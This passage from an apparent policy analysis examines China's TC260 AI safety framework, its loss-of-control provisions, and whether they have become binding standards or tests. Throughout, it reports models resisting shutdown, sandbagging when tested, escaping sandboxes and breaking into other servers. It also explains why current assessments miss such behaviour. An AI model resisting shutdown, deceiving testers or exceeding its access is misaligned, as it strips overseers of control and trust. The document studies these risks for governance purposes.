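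Much depends on what counts as an incident. Suppose a developer's model disables a shutdown script during an internal test and an engineer notices within a minute. A scheme that grades incidents by damage would rank this event at the bottom or leave it out because it harmed nobody, even though it is among the most informative events the company could report about loss of control.

### How the grading works

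Under principle 1.2 of version 3.0, those responsible grade a risk and then match the countermeasures to the grade. SESEC notes that version 1.0 contained only the idea of grading AI systems. The three factors TC260 added in version 2.0 are the nature of the application, the level of intelligence and the scale of use. The five grades are low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. Principle 1.2 lists the three factors with a word that can mean "such as" (等), so others may count too.

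The principle gives no formula for combining the three factors into one grade, and the choice of formula makes a large difference. Suppose an assessor scores each factor from 1 to 5, matching the five grades, for an open-weight coding agent that thousands of programmers have downloaded. Writing software is a fairly ordinary use (2), the agent is highly capable (4), and it has spread widely (4). A power company then uses the same agent in one control room to plan and carry out switching operations on the grid. This use is about as sensitive as possible (5), the agent's capability is unchanged (4), and only one organisation uses it this way (1). These scores are illustrative and do not come from TC260.

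| Way of combining the scores | Coding agent (2, 4, 4) | Same agent on the grid (5, 4, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the highest score | 4, major | 5, extremely serious |
| Take the average | 3.3, considerable | 3.3, considerable |
| Multiply the scores | 32 | 20 |

Averaging the scores puts the programmer's assistant and the grid controller in the same grade. Multiplying them, as many risk matrices do, ranks the grid controller as safer. Only the first method gives the answer nearly anyone would expect. The scale factor causes the problem. If "scale" means the number of people who depend on the grid rather than the number of organisations running the agent, the grid controller's last score rises from 1 to 5 and its average rises to 4.7. Two honest assessors could therefore reach grades two steps apart while agreeing on all the facts.

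The countermeasures follow fairly naturally from the grade. An extremely serious grade would justify a human decision before each switching operation and a stop control that the agent cannot access. The programmer's version could run for hours and need approval only before changing a live system.

Grading by use creates a problem for companies that publish model weights. Of the three factors, only the level of intelligence is a property of the model itself. The developer cannot know in advance that a power company will use its agent, and by the time one does, the weights are already public. A high grade for that use therefore gives the grid operator a reason to act, but it comes too late to affect the release.

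Level of intelligence is also the factor that a misbehaving model could distort. TC260 reports in version 3.0 that some models deliberately perform worse when they notice they are being tested. If the coding agent did this and the assessor marked its intelligence as 2 instead of 4, both averages in the table would fall from 3.3 to 2.7. The highest-score method would work better here, because the other factors would keep both grades unchanged.

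Sheehan and Singer find the scheme rather high-level and a bit bureaucratic, and say its drafters want regulators in each sector to adapt it. An energy regulator could define what "scale" means for a grid. A formal standard on grading, which AI Safety in China lists among TC260's drafting priorities for 2026, could set how everyone combines the factors.

### Agents in version 3.0

TC260's Framework 3.0 has a separate appendix on agents, titled "Agentic AI risk management framework". Principle 1.2 sets out the steps for handling any risk: follow how the technology is developing, analyse the risks, grade them, match measures to the grades, and keep adjusting as conditions change. Under principle 1.3, model and algorithm developers, service providers, and users should have clear and separate safety responsibilities.

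This applies to four groups of agent risk that the main text names. The last column below applies TC260's three-way division of responsibility to each group, based on who could most easily act. TC260 does not make this allocation itself.

| Agent risk in 3.0 | What can go wrong | Who could most easily act |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and permissions | Stolen credentials, impersonation or excessive permissions let an agent use tools or data it should not | The service provider that issues the permissions, and the user who grants them |
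| Reasoning and planning | The agent misreads the intention, strays from the path, or has its goal hijacked | The model developer |
| Calling tools and executing | Someone hijacks or poisons a tool, or contaminates the answers it returns | The service provider |
| Memory | The agent keeps what it should not, or an attacker corrupts or steals its memory | The service provider |

In state media accounts of version 3.0, companies have most of the responsibility. 央广网 reports that they should build safety into every stage of a product, from design and development through launch and operation to withdrawal. Government departments concentrate on rules, standards and monitoring. Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance, an industry body, said associations could publish case studies, pass on incident notices, and draft group standards that might later become national ones. Withdrawal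 is difficult with agents, since one that has stored passwords or scheduled its own tasks may keep acting after the company has closed the product.

Most of what the table describes involves an attacker or carelessly granted permissions. The reasoning and planning category comes closest to loss of control, but TC260 attributes those failures to limits in the agent's design, a changed environment or malicious interference. Version 3.0 covers agents that understand a rule and break it to finish a task elsewhere, under model safety and cyberattack, so a company that managed only the four agent risks could overlook this behavior. Giving an agent only the permissions its task needs helps with both kinds of risk. An agent without access to the grid's protection settings cannot change them, whether a hacker has misled it or it has found a shortcut by itself.

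In *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the newsletter AI Safety in China found a similar balance in a Chinese report on agent threats. The report dealt mostly with near-term problems such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and cascading failures. It also included limits on autonomy and ways to intervene in a system, which the newsletter took as a sign of some concern about losing human control.

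A guide for assistant-type agents is much more specific than the Framework. Xinhua's website and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body under the industry ministry, published it with other organisations in June 2026 (新华网, *《智能助手类智能体安全分级规范与建设指南》发布*, 2026). The guide sets requirements for each stage of an agent's loop, which covers input, perception, decision, memory, tools, execution and collaboration. At the tool stage, for example, a gateway and minimal permissions limit what the agent can call. At the execution stage, the agent works in a sandbox and a person reviews high-risk operations. In financial services, a person must review every operation that moves money. The guide also specifies how to check these requirements, through document review, inspection of settings, penetration testing (in which experts attack the system with permission)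 and tests of the business process.

Level 5, the highest in the June guide, marks the best-protected agent, whereas the fifth grade in TC260's Framework marks the greatest danger. Xinhua's praise for the guide carries little weight, because its site is reporting on its own product and the article recommends the agency's archive as a trustworthy source of knowledge for agents. The guide's test methods still show that Chinese drafters can write checkable requirements for agents when they choose to. But penetration testing may not reveal a model that behaves well only under observation, because it tests how an agent resists attacks from outside.

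### The provisions as instructions

To carry out a provision, an engineer needs to know who must act, when, how to check the result, and what happens if the check fails. The table applies these questions to the five countermeasures as TC260 worded them in the versions discussed above.

| Countermeasure | First in | Actor | Threshold | Test | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control with the final decision | 2.0 | None named | "Critical stages", undefined | None | None |
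| Circuit breakers and one-click control | 2.0 | None named | "Extreme situations", undefined | None | None |
| Excluding weapons data | 1.0 | Developers | "Sensitive" data in named fields | None | None |
| Checking flaws from open models | 2.0 | None named | None | An assessment, with no method | None |
| Incident monitoring and response | 1.0, and in the loss-of-control principle since 3.0 | Companies and government, in general terms | None | None | None |

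The last column is empty because the Framework is advice. TC260 could have avoided leaving the others empty. Actors are missing partly because version 2.0 organizes its guidelines by stage of a system's life, whereas 1.0 organized them by audience. Stages work well when a single company trains, deploys and runs a model, as ByteDance does with Doubao. But when DeepSeek trains a model, a start-up adapts it and a hospital runs it, a duty attached to "deployment" may fall to two of these organizations or to none.

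TC260 came closest to setting a capability threshold in version 1.0, where it proposed registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities reached "a certain threshold", but it gave no number. In version 2.0 it called for an AI safety assessment system, though Sheehan and Singer point out that the science of measuring these risks is immature everywhere.

The rule on weapons data is the easiest to act on, since a developer can at least search its training data for the named subjects. The rule on human control matters most for a model that resists its operators, but its wording is among the vaguest of the five. A more specific version might require the developer to give the agent 1,000 stop orders in the middle of tasks before release, with the stop script within the agent's reach. If the agent interfered even once, the developer could not release it with permission to run commands.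 These numbers are invented, and a specialist might choose quite different ones, but a regulator could check whether a company had complied.

### A company framework with thresholds

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is built around critical capability levels, the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. Before any external launch of a model that has reached a relevant level, the company conducts a safety case review, a detailed analysis showing how it has reduced the risks to manageable levels (Google DeepMind, 2025). A week after TC260 published version 2.0 of China's framework, the company extended this review to large internal deployments of models that could do advanced machine-learning research.

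Those provisions answer most of the four questions. Google DeepMind is the actor, the capability level is the threshold, the review is the test, and launch has to wait for the review. The company has since added an earlier trigger, according to a newsletter's summary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. New "tracked" levels start a proportionate assessment when a risk becomes significant but before it becomes critical. The new version also raises the security standard for misuse risks to cover insiders and well-funded attackers.

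METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a better source for a numerical threshold. METR, an American organisation that evaluates advanced models, wrote it as a template for an imaginary developer. Its cyber tier begins when a model can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that take a typical human expert eight hours. The developer must protect the weights against most malicious attackers before building such a model, and must verify customers' identities before offering them its advanced hacking abilities. It also runs lighter tests each time the effective computing power behind the model doubles and before giving the model new tools. METR warns that these measures may be insufficient and that the template does not represent its recommendations.

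TC260 lists the same dangers but mainly grades uses, whereas a capability threshold applies to the model before anyone has chosen a use. For the coding agent in the worked example, METR's template would have the developer judge the risk before release, while TC260's grading leaves that judgement to the power company afterwards. The difference is serious for open-weight models, because their developers have only one chance to decide. Chinese conditions don't rule out capability thresholds, since Shanghai AI Laboratory has a voluntary framework for frontier risks. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies that framework to current models.

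Company frameworks have their own weakness. Google DeepMind chooses its levels, judges whether it has made the risk "manageable", and can rewrite the document when it likes. Its framework also covers only one company, whereas TC260 addresses developers across China, including firms that would never write a framework unprompted. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets risk tiers for loss of control and has a procedure for reporting critical safety incidents to outsiders, but it too is a company's account of how it will govern itself.

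### Why TC260 might prefer to stay vague

Wen defends flexibility as a way to keep up with changing risks. He told state television that the measures should become stricter when a risk turns out high and looser when it turns out low, rather than aim for a fixed balance between safety and innovation. He thinks companies have their own reason to follow advice, because doing so earns users' trust. Sheehan and Singer describe a similar hope among Chinese policymakers that standards and model evaluations, which officials can revise often and write with leading engineers, will make burdensome regulation unnecessary.

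The dates give this some support. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and by mid-September TC260 had published a description of the same kind of behaviour. A statute would have taken far longer. A precise threshold can also become outdated. If TC260 had set a limit in 2024 on the length of hacking task a model could complete, it would probably have had to revise it by 2026. Developers, and perhaps models, can also aim to stay just below a known limit. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft 3.0, said in the report carried by 央广网 that the content, range and settings of tests should change as the technology does.

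The argument for flexibility works best for dangers that appear gradually and can be corrected. A bank that discovers a flaw in its assistant can take it offline, consult next year's version of the Framework and try again. The argument works much less well for irreversible decisions, most clearly the release of a capable model's weights. A developer deciding whether to release weights now gains little from guidance that will improve next September. TC260 could also leave every number open and still state, clause by clause, whether the duty belongs to the company that trains a model or the one that runs it.

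## Whether the provisions have become binding rules

None of the Framework's provisions on loss of control has become a binding rule so far. The nearest candidate is a mandatory standard on agent security, which entered the official drafting plan in July 2026. Sheehan and Singer suggested that the Framework could preview technical standards and possibly regulations, and on some subjects it has. China already has an extensive system of AI rules, filings and standards (Carr, 2026, *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI*), but very little of it concerns a model that ignores its operators.

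### The provision that became mandatory

In version 1.0, TC260 proposed standards for labelling AI-generated content, with explicit labels that people can see or hear and implicit ones in a file's metadata. Labelling became a legal requirement within a year, on 1 September 2025, when two sets of rules took effect. The mandatory standard GB 45438-2025 covers how to apply both kinds of label, and measures from the CAC and three other departments cover who must apply them.

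The Framework probably did little to speed up the labelling rules. The CAC published its draft labelling measures on 14 September 2024, five days after TC260 released version 1.0, so officials must have been working on labels for some time, and TC260 was writing down what its regulator already intended to do.

Labelling was also an easy subject for a rule. The duty falls on identifiable companies, an inspector can check a video for a label in seconds, and labels help the authorities police online content, which they care about most. A rule on loss of control would have none of these advantages. GB 45438-2025 doesn't deal with the subject, so a developer could comply with it even if its model rewrote its own shutdown script.

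### A standard on loss of control, planned since 2025

In January 2025, TC260 published a draft AI Safety Standards System for comment, listing the standards needed to carry out version 1.0 of the framework. The draft covers 24 current and future standards, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). Some already existed or were being developed, including work on the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. TC260 also planned new standards on loss of control, safety alignment, risk assessment and agent safety.

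To address loss of control, TC260 proposed an "AI Safety Guardrails Construction Guide", but Concordia AI could not tell whether anyone was writing it. Guardrails are controls around a model that block certain inputs, outputs or actions. A filter outside the model can stop an agent from editing a shutdown script, but it would do much less about a model that deliberately underperforms in a test, because a wrong answer looks harmless.

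The map is a draft plan for documents, most of which would be voluntary. But it is the clearest sign that TC260 meant to turn its warning about loss of control into a separate standard.

In a parallel programme, the industry ministry set up a committee on AI standards in December 2024. In March 2025 the committee published a draft guide to the standards it wanted, covering topics such as interpretability, risk classification and agent safety. Concordia AI considers the target of two to three years a promising sign of commitment. However, all industry standards are recommended under the Standardization Law, so even a finished set would not be binding by itself.

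AI Safety in China reports that TC260 announced a separate working group for AI safety, Working Group 9 (WG9), on 20 March 2026. WG9 was set up to take over work from a group on emerging technologies that also handled quantum computing. Its chair is Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory. At the first meeting, on 31 March, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to explore recognising each other's test results. The four vice-chairs come from CNCERT-CC, CAICT, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and a state centre that evaluates information security.

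On 4 April, TC260 published its priorities for the year:

- classifying and grading the security of AI applications
- assessing the maturity of AI security capabilities
- the security of human-like interactive services
- agent safety
- guardrails
- data security and personal information

The list does not name loss of control, though work on agents and guardrails would cover some of it. Despite Zhou's remarks, the list reflects the priorities of a cybersecurity committee that has many ordinary AI products to deal with.

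The newsletter AI Safety in China expected WG9 to revise the map of standards as one of its first tasks, because TC260 had not updated the map after publishing version 2.0. It interprets the new group as a sign that AI safety is becoming more important. The newsletter disclosed that its publisher, Concordia AI, later joined WG9, which gives Concordia good access and perhaps some reason for optimism.

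### Grading risks and responding to incidents

TC260 moved quickly on two general provisions of version 2.0. In September 2025 it began to organise a standard on grading, titled "Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Application", and invited experts to take part, according to SESEC. Grading was still a drafting priority in April 2026.

The word "application" in the title suggests that the standard will keep the Framework's focus on uses, so a developer that only publishes weights might have nothing to grade. TC260 could solve this by adding a separate grade for a model's own capability, but the title does not indicate that it will.

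TC260 published the emergency-response guide on 22 September 2025, a week after version 2.0. It is a practice guide, so it is advisory. It is mainly for companies that provide AI services. AI Safety in China lists three types of incident in the guide: harmful content, data security failures such as leaks and poisoning, and cyberattacks such as tampering with a model.

A company grades an incident at one of four levels, based on the importance of the affected services or data, the business loss, and the harm to society.

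| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Especially major | Large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security |
| 2 | Major | Mass leakage of sensitive personal data |
| 3 | Significant | |
| 4 | General | |

AI Safety in China found only brief references to AI-driven cyberattacks in the guide and none to loss of control. The cases TC260 described a year later in version 3.0 show the gap. An agent that breaks into another company's servers could count as a cyberattack, although the guide's examples are attacks on AI systems. A model that hides its abilities from its testers fits none of the guide's types, because it has leaked no data, attacked no network and produced no illegal content.

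The procedures could still help companies that practise them to stop a misbehaving agent. TC260 advises companies to monitor a model's inputs, outputs, parameters and traffic in real time, send automatic alerts, run drills, and contain incidents by suspending the service or retraining the model. The containment advice assumes that someone can suspend the service, so it suits Doubao better than an open-weight model running on other people's computers.

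The guide also describes how companies should notify regulators of significant incidents, but the binding duty to report comes from a CAC rule, in force since November 2025, that requires network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents. A damaging break-in by an AI agent could therefore be reportable because of the damage to the network, but a failed shutdown in a laboratory probably would not be.

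China's National Emergency Response Plan, revised in February 2025, also lists AI safety among the risks that need monitoring, alongside animal epidemics and financial anomalies, according to Concordia AI. This gives officials a reason to watch for AI emergencies but does not change developers' duties.

### Article 20, ethics committees and AI companions

The highest-ranking instrument, Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law, does the least to make the provisions binding. The legislature added the article on 28 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Under it, the state will support AI research and the supply of data and computing power, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring, evaluation and safety oversight.

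These are all tasks for the state. The article is in the law's chapter on supporting and promoting cybersecurity, and AI Safety in China concludes that it creates no new binding obligations for developers. The article does not mention loss of control. It is probably useful as a foundation for later rules, because a regulator that wants to require tests for deception or shutdown can cite a statute that calls for better evaluation.

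The ethics review measures, which the industry ministry and nine other institutions issued on 2 April 2026, make AI ethics committees compulsory at companies, universities and research institutes. The committee has to review a project before work on it starts. The draft had required a committee only "where conditions permit", but the final text dropped that phrase. Certain high-risk projects need a further review by experts. An institution may send its reviews to an outside service centre, but the same centre cannot carry out both reviews of one project, according to AI Safety in China.

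Unlike most Chinese AI rules, these measures apply to research before there is a product. This is valuable because loss of control can occur during research. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were being tested at the time and had not been sold to users. A committee that reviewed such a test beforehand could have asked whether the test environment was really isolated.

It is unclear whether a Chinese committee would ask, since the company appoints its own committee and much depends on which projects count as high-risk. China's general research-ethics rules of 2023 already provide for expert review of, among other things, highly autonomous decision systems in settings that involve risks to safety or health. That description could cover an agent that plans switching operations on a power grid but might not cover a coding agent in a test environment, though the coding agent's behaviour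 may be more worrying. CAICT and the China Electronics Standardization Institute, a state standards body, plan supporting standards on assessing ethical risk, and those could settle which projects count as high-risk.

Chinese regulators softened a proposed requirement for human intervention in their rule on AI companions. The CAC's draft of December 2025 would have required a person to take over the conversation in high-risk situations, such as when a user talked about suicide. The final rule, which the CAC and four other agencies issued on 10 April 2026 and which took effect on 15 July, instead requires companies to take necessary intervention measures and contact a guardian or emergency contact. AI Safety in China says the final version removed requirements that companies would have struggled to meet at scale.

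The concern with AI companions is harm to vulnerable users, not that a companion will escape. Still, the CAC wrote a duty of human takeover into a draft binding rule and then retreated from it. Requiring human approval at every "critical stage" of an agent's work would raise the same cost problem much more often.

The narrow scope of existing rules is a further obstacle. A group of Chinese legal and industry experts, including staff of Alibaba and DeepSeek, wrote in *Science* in 2025 that Chinese regulation focuses on providers of AI services and exempts scientific research and open-sourcing models. They generally favoured this approach but suggested "a more cautious approach" to frontier models, according to AI Safety in China. The ethics measures have since narrowed the research exemption. A developer that only publishes weights can still avoid many of the duties of a company that offers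 a chatbot to the public, including the pre-launch safety assessment.

### From agent guidelines to a mandatory standard

The Framework's language has spread furthest in policy on AI agents. In May 2026, the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning agency) and the industry ministry jointly issued the guidelines that named "operational loss of control" as a security risk. The guidelines are titled 《智能体规范应用与创新发展实施意见》, roughly "Implementing Opinions on the Standardised Application and Innovative Development of Agents". According to Zhao Jingwu's column in the newspaper Legal Daily, *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务* (2026), they define an agent as an intelligent system capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution.

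Two ideas in the guidelines closely resemble countermeasures in the Framework. One is that developers should get better at discovering, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper agent behaviour, which is the purpose of a circuit breaker. The other is that users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions.

Reuters reported in The Straits Times that the guidelines "require" developers to improve in this way, but their title, which calls them "opinions" (意见), suggests a weaker obligation. Opinions are policy documents that set out what the government wants from officials and industry, whereas Chinese departmental rules are normally called "provisions" (规定) or "measures" (办法). A company that ignored the guidelines would displease three powerful departments, which is a serious matter in China. But it would be hard to identify which requirement it had violated, because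 the guidelines don't specify how much better at blocking a developer must become, or by when.

Even so, these ideas have gained official standing since version 2.0 of the framework, where final human decisions and emergency stops were technical advice from a standards committee. In May 2026, three departments made related ideas their declared policy.

Most of the detailed work on agents followed the rapid adoption of the OpenClaw agent in China in early 2026, which led several authorities to issue security warnings. TC260 drafted a practice guide covering its installation, configuration, use and removal. It then published the 90-page report on agent threats, which identifies eleven threats and proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next one to two years. AI Safety in China expects a basic security framework for agents to come first.

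The proposed standard on collaboration between agents could matter more. If it tested for unauthorised communication, it would directly address what happened in the Hugging Face case, but TC260's proposal could equally be about agents that are meant to work together.

In June 2026, China published seven national standards on how AI agents connect, covering overall architecture, identity codes, identity management, and how agents describe themselves, find each other, interact and call tools. Zhao Yining (2026), in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列7项国家标准发布*, reports that the standards will support uniform identity checks and full traceability, and does not describe them as mandatory. Traceability would help investigators work out which agent did what, but mostly for agents that follow the protocol. An agent that has escaped its sandbox may have no reason to present its identity code.

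The most important step came in July, when the Standardization Administration approved a project for a mandatory national standard, "Basic Requirements for the Security of Agent Applications" (《智能体应用安全基本要求》). Its number is 20263116-Q-252, where Q means mandatory. The state telecoms company China Mobile, the China Electronics Standardization Institute and CNCERT-CC lead the drafting, and the CAC's Party office is in charge of the standard. 新华网's *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (2026) calls it the world's first mandatory national standard on agent security.

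If the project succeeds, it will have real force. The drafters want testable requirements that regulators can use for supervision and market access, which would fill several gaps in the Framework.

Although described as mandatory, the project covers only part of the Framework's concern about loss of control. 新华网 lists the risks as information leaks, loss of control over permissions (权限失控), misuse of tools and deviation from intent. Loss of control over permissions means an agent has access it should not have, and deviation from intent could be a misunderstanding. Drafters could use either heading to require tests of whether an agent seizes extra permissions or ignores a stop order, but they could also satisfy both with just a list of access settings.

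The standard would also apply only to agents offered to the public. It would not obviously have covered OpenAI's agents, which escaped during an internal evaluation, or Kimi K3, which got past a sandbox that testers had built for it. Companies often give their most capable agents the widest access internally before release, and a rule that applies only from launch would not address the risk during that period.

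The project was at an early stage when the press reported it. WG9 discussed how to write the standard at a meeting on 18 July, according to 新浪网's *重磅！六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见* (2026). That report is unsigned and deserves some caution. The labelling rules took almost a year to go from public draft to legal force. If a draft agent standard appeared in early 2027 and moved at the same pace, it would bind companies from about the beginning of 2028. By then TC260 would normally have published version 4.0 of the Framework.

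At the July meeting, WG9's members also voted on moving six guidance documents towards public consultation. These cover the safe use of AI in broadcasting, education, finance, health, emergency management and government services. Guidance documents rank below recommended standards, but these could give regulators in each sector a version of the Framework adapted to their work. Sheehan and Singer thought TC260's drafters wanted this.

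Other work on agents has continued through the autumn. DoNews reports that the industry ministry's latest batch of proposed standards includes security requirements for the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools and data (*AI智能体标准立项，安全治理从模型走向接口协议*, 2026). In November, twenty organisations, including CAICT, Alibaba and the ByteDance company Douyin, launched a voluntary convention on agents (人民网, *智能体安全互联有了自律公约*, 2026). A new national plan for digital development calls for better assessment and filing of agents. Zhao Jingwu supports firmer protection, partly because an out-of-control agent can scan for weaknesses and try passwords without tiring, while defenders still rely on people.

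### The prospects for a national AI law

China has no comprehensive AI law and says it is still studying one. In March 2025, the Standing Committee of the legislature promised only to "strengthen legislative research" on AI. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026, Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up its research on broader AI legislation. This does not commit the legislature to passing a law.

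Legal scholars have gone much further than the government, and their drafts show what a binding rule on loss of control might look like.

A group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research academy, regularly updates an AI Model Law. In early 2026 it published an outline of changes for version 4.0, which would require developers of foundation models to monitor and assess risks throughout a model's life and take technical measures against catastrophes set off by "technical loss of control" or cascading failures. These requirements would also apply to agents. Scholars at the China University of Political Science and Law, whose group published a draft law in 2024, also listed loss of control among extreme risks that the law cannot ignore. They called for safety standards for frontier technology, warning systems, emergency procedures and clear accountability, according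 to AI Safety in China.

Both proposals included risk warnings and emergency response months before Xi Jinping's speech in Shanghai. This makes it more likely that his speechwriters and TC260 drew on an established vocabulary of Chinese emergency management, as well as on each other.

The CASS outline puts the duty on the model's developer, which the Framework avoids doing. Under such a law, a company that published open weights could not easily argue that the hospital or power company using them was responsible for everything. The outline gives no threshold for an "extreme" risk, so standards would still have to set a numerical one.

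The April 2026 draft "AI Basic Law" by Nanjing University scholars is 13 pages long and leaves the details to later regulations. It bans certain uses, such as large-scale unlawful surveillance, and classifies others as high-risk, including AI in critical infrastructure and systems whose capacity for automated decisions may trigger systemic risk. A grid-control agent would be high-risk, but a model that resists shutdown during development would be harder to classify because the draft mainly sorts AI by use.

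A proposal by Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University, would affect open-weight developers more directly. They think open-source models don't urgently need regulation yet, but that a jump in capabilities could change this quickly. They want a permanent centre to assess the risks, using three tiers based on a model's capability and how widely it could spread. The highest tier is for very capable models that would pose a serious threat in malicious hands. This is one of the few Chinese proposals that would start from a model's capability and consider how it is released, though it addresses misuse rather than loss of control.

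Two articles published in official media in April 2026 argued against a general AI law, AI Safety in China reports. They said that conditions were "not ripe" and that a systematic law was "not advisable" because it would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology. This objection is fair to a law full of technical thresholds, but much weaker against a short rule requiring developers to be able to stop their own systems, which should remain sensible however capable models become.

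TC260 itself leans towards flexibility. Principle 1.1 in version 3.0 of its framework calls for a tolerant attitude to AI research and use, and for "sandbox" regulation, in which companies try new products under supervision with some room for error. The introduction to the principles makes innovation the first priority. Loss-of-control rules have to compete with that priority, even in a document meant to prevent loss of control.

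Experts were still drafting AI laws in the autumn of 2026, and Concordia AI covered expert drafts in its briefing of 15 October. A draft has no legal standing until the government or the legislature adopts it.

### Where each provision stands

The table classifies the Framework's provisions by the strongest related instrument as of early December 2026. "Recommended" includes policy guidance and practice guides, and "in drafting" includes approved projects without a final text. The first four rows cover provisions that are not specific to loss of control.

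| Provision | Closest instrument | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling AI-generated content | GB 45438-2025, in force since September 2025 | Binding |
| Ethical oversight of AI research | Ethics review measures, April 2026 | Binding, with no specific duty on loss of control |
| Grading risks | TC260 standard on grading AI applications, begun September 2025 | In drafting |
| Incident monitoring and response | Emergency-response guide, September 2025 | Recommended, with no category for loss of control |
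| Human control of final decisions | Agent guidelines, May 2026 | Recommended, for agents |
| Circuit breakers and one-click control | Agent guidelines, on intervening and blocking | Recommended, in general terms |
| Limits on agents' permissions | Mandatory agent standard, approved as a project in July 2026 | In drafting, for agents offered to the public |
| Preventing a model from resisting shutdown or deceiving testers | None that names the behaviour | Absent |
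| Preventing AI from escaping human control altogether | Loss-of-control standard, on TC260's map since January 2025 | Absent, though planned |
| Excluding weapons data from training | None specific to weapons data | Absent |
| Checking flaws inherited from open models | None specific to inherited flaws | Absent |

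## Whether developers must test for loss of control

As of early December 2026, no company in China has to test a model for loss of control before releasing it. A company that opens a generative AI service to the public must first complete a demanding safety assessment, but it covers the training data, the content of the model's answers and how the service is run. CAICT, the research body under the industry ministry, added loss of control to its benchmark in February 2026. Companies choose whether to take part, and the results reported so far in 2026 cover other subjects.

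### What a company does before it opens a service

Article 17 of the Interim Measures for generative AI services requires a security assessment, and the company files the service with the regulator (备案). According to SESEC, TC260 gave that assessment a clear standard in early 2024, when it published the technical document TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed and took effect on 1 November 2025 (Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025).

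The new standard is formally voluntary, as the "T" in its number indicates. However, TC260 wrote it to support filing, mainly for services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, so a company that ignored it would put its launch at risk. CSET, which translated both documents, considers it unclear whether the stricter parts can be enforced, given that Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

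To prepare for testing, the company must build a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which it updates weekly, and a bank of at least 2,000 questions likely to draw out bad answers. It also needs two banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. The questions it should answer cover subjects such as China's political system, its history and its heroic martyrs, probably because a model could otherwise pass by refusing everything political.

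The bank of 2,000 questions has to cover 31 risks in five groups:

- content that violates "socialist core values", such as subversion, separatism, terrorism and pornography (8 risks)
- discrimination (9)
- commercial violations, such as copyright infringement (5)
- violations of other people's rights, such as defamation (7)
- inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services, such as medical information (2)

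Each of the 17 risks in the first two groups needs at least 50 questions, and each of the other 14 needs at least 20. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, of which 850 are about core values or discrimination. The company chooses the remaining 870, so it could include questions about weapons or deception, but it is not required to.

Next the company draws samples and scores them. The numbers are the same in both documents.

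| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

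People score one sample of the model's answers and software scores another, and both samples must reach 90%.

The rest of the assessment is mostly inspection of records and the service itself. For example, users must be able to stop the company from training on their chats, and the standard suggests that they should be able to reach that option within four clicks. Under TC260-003, the company marked every provision as conforming, non-conforming or not applicable, and attached its evidence. Three senior people signed the report, including the company's legal representative. The company could do the assessment itself or hire a third party. Both documents call for a new internal assessment after an important update to the model.

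Regulators may ask a model their own questions before accepting a filing. If they test for loss of control in private, these documents would not show it.

### Why the question banks miss loss of control

Each test in the banks is a question, and the assessor judges the answer. If the coding agent from the earlier example rewrites its shutdown script to finish a task, it has written a few lines of ordinary code, and none of the 31 risks covers what it did. The agent could score 100% on the assessment and still resist every attempt to stop it.

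Tests can overstate a model's safety if the model behaves well only when it notices it is being tested. *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, CAICT's January 2026 report on AI safety governance, cites research in which models with strong reasoning and memory deliberately behaved more safely during tests and relapsed in realistic settings. The researchers saw this in reasoning models with 32 billion to 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek's full R1 model has 671 billion.

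The pass marks are also unsuitable for loss of control. CAICT's January report describes an experiment by Palisade Research, an American organisation, in which OpenAI's o3 model refused to shut down in 7 of 100 tests. Its 93% compliance would clear the standard's 90% mark. That mark makes some sense for a chatbot, because one offensive answer in ten does limited damage and the company can add filters, but an agent with access to a power grid needs to stop every time it is told to.

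Detecting rare failures also requires larger samples. If an agent sabotages its shutdown once in every 1,000 shutdown attempts, a sample of 300 attempts has a 74% chance of missing the problem. With 3,000 attempts, the chance falls to about 5%. These figures assume that the agent behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, which a deceptive model would not do.

Three provisions in the 2025 standard relate more closely to loss of control. Companies must regularly inspect their models for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour, and repair any they find. They must separate the environment where they train a model from the one where it serves users. They must also have emergency management measures for the model.

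A company could build on all three provisions to address loss of control. A search for backdoors might uncover other hidden behaviour, and a good emergency plan would include a way to stop the model. But assessors mainly check these provisions by reading documents and records, and the reasons behind them are conventional. For example, the standard gives leaks and improper access as the reasons for separating environments, so a company can comply without considering whether an agent could escape from either one.

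### A warning that TC260 dropped

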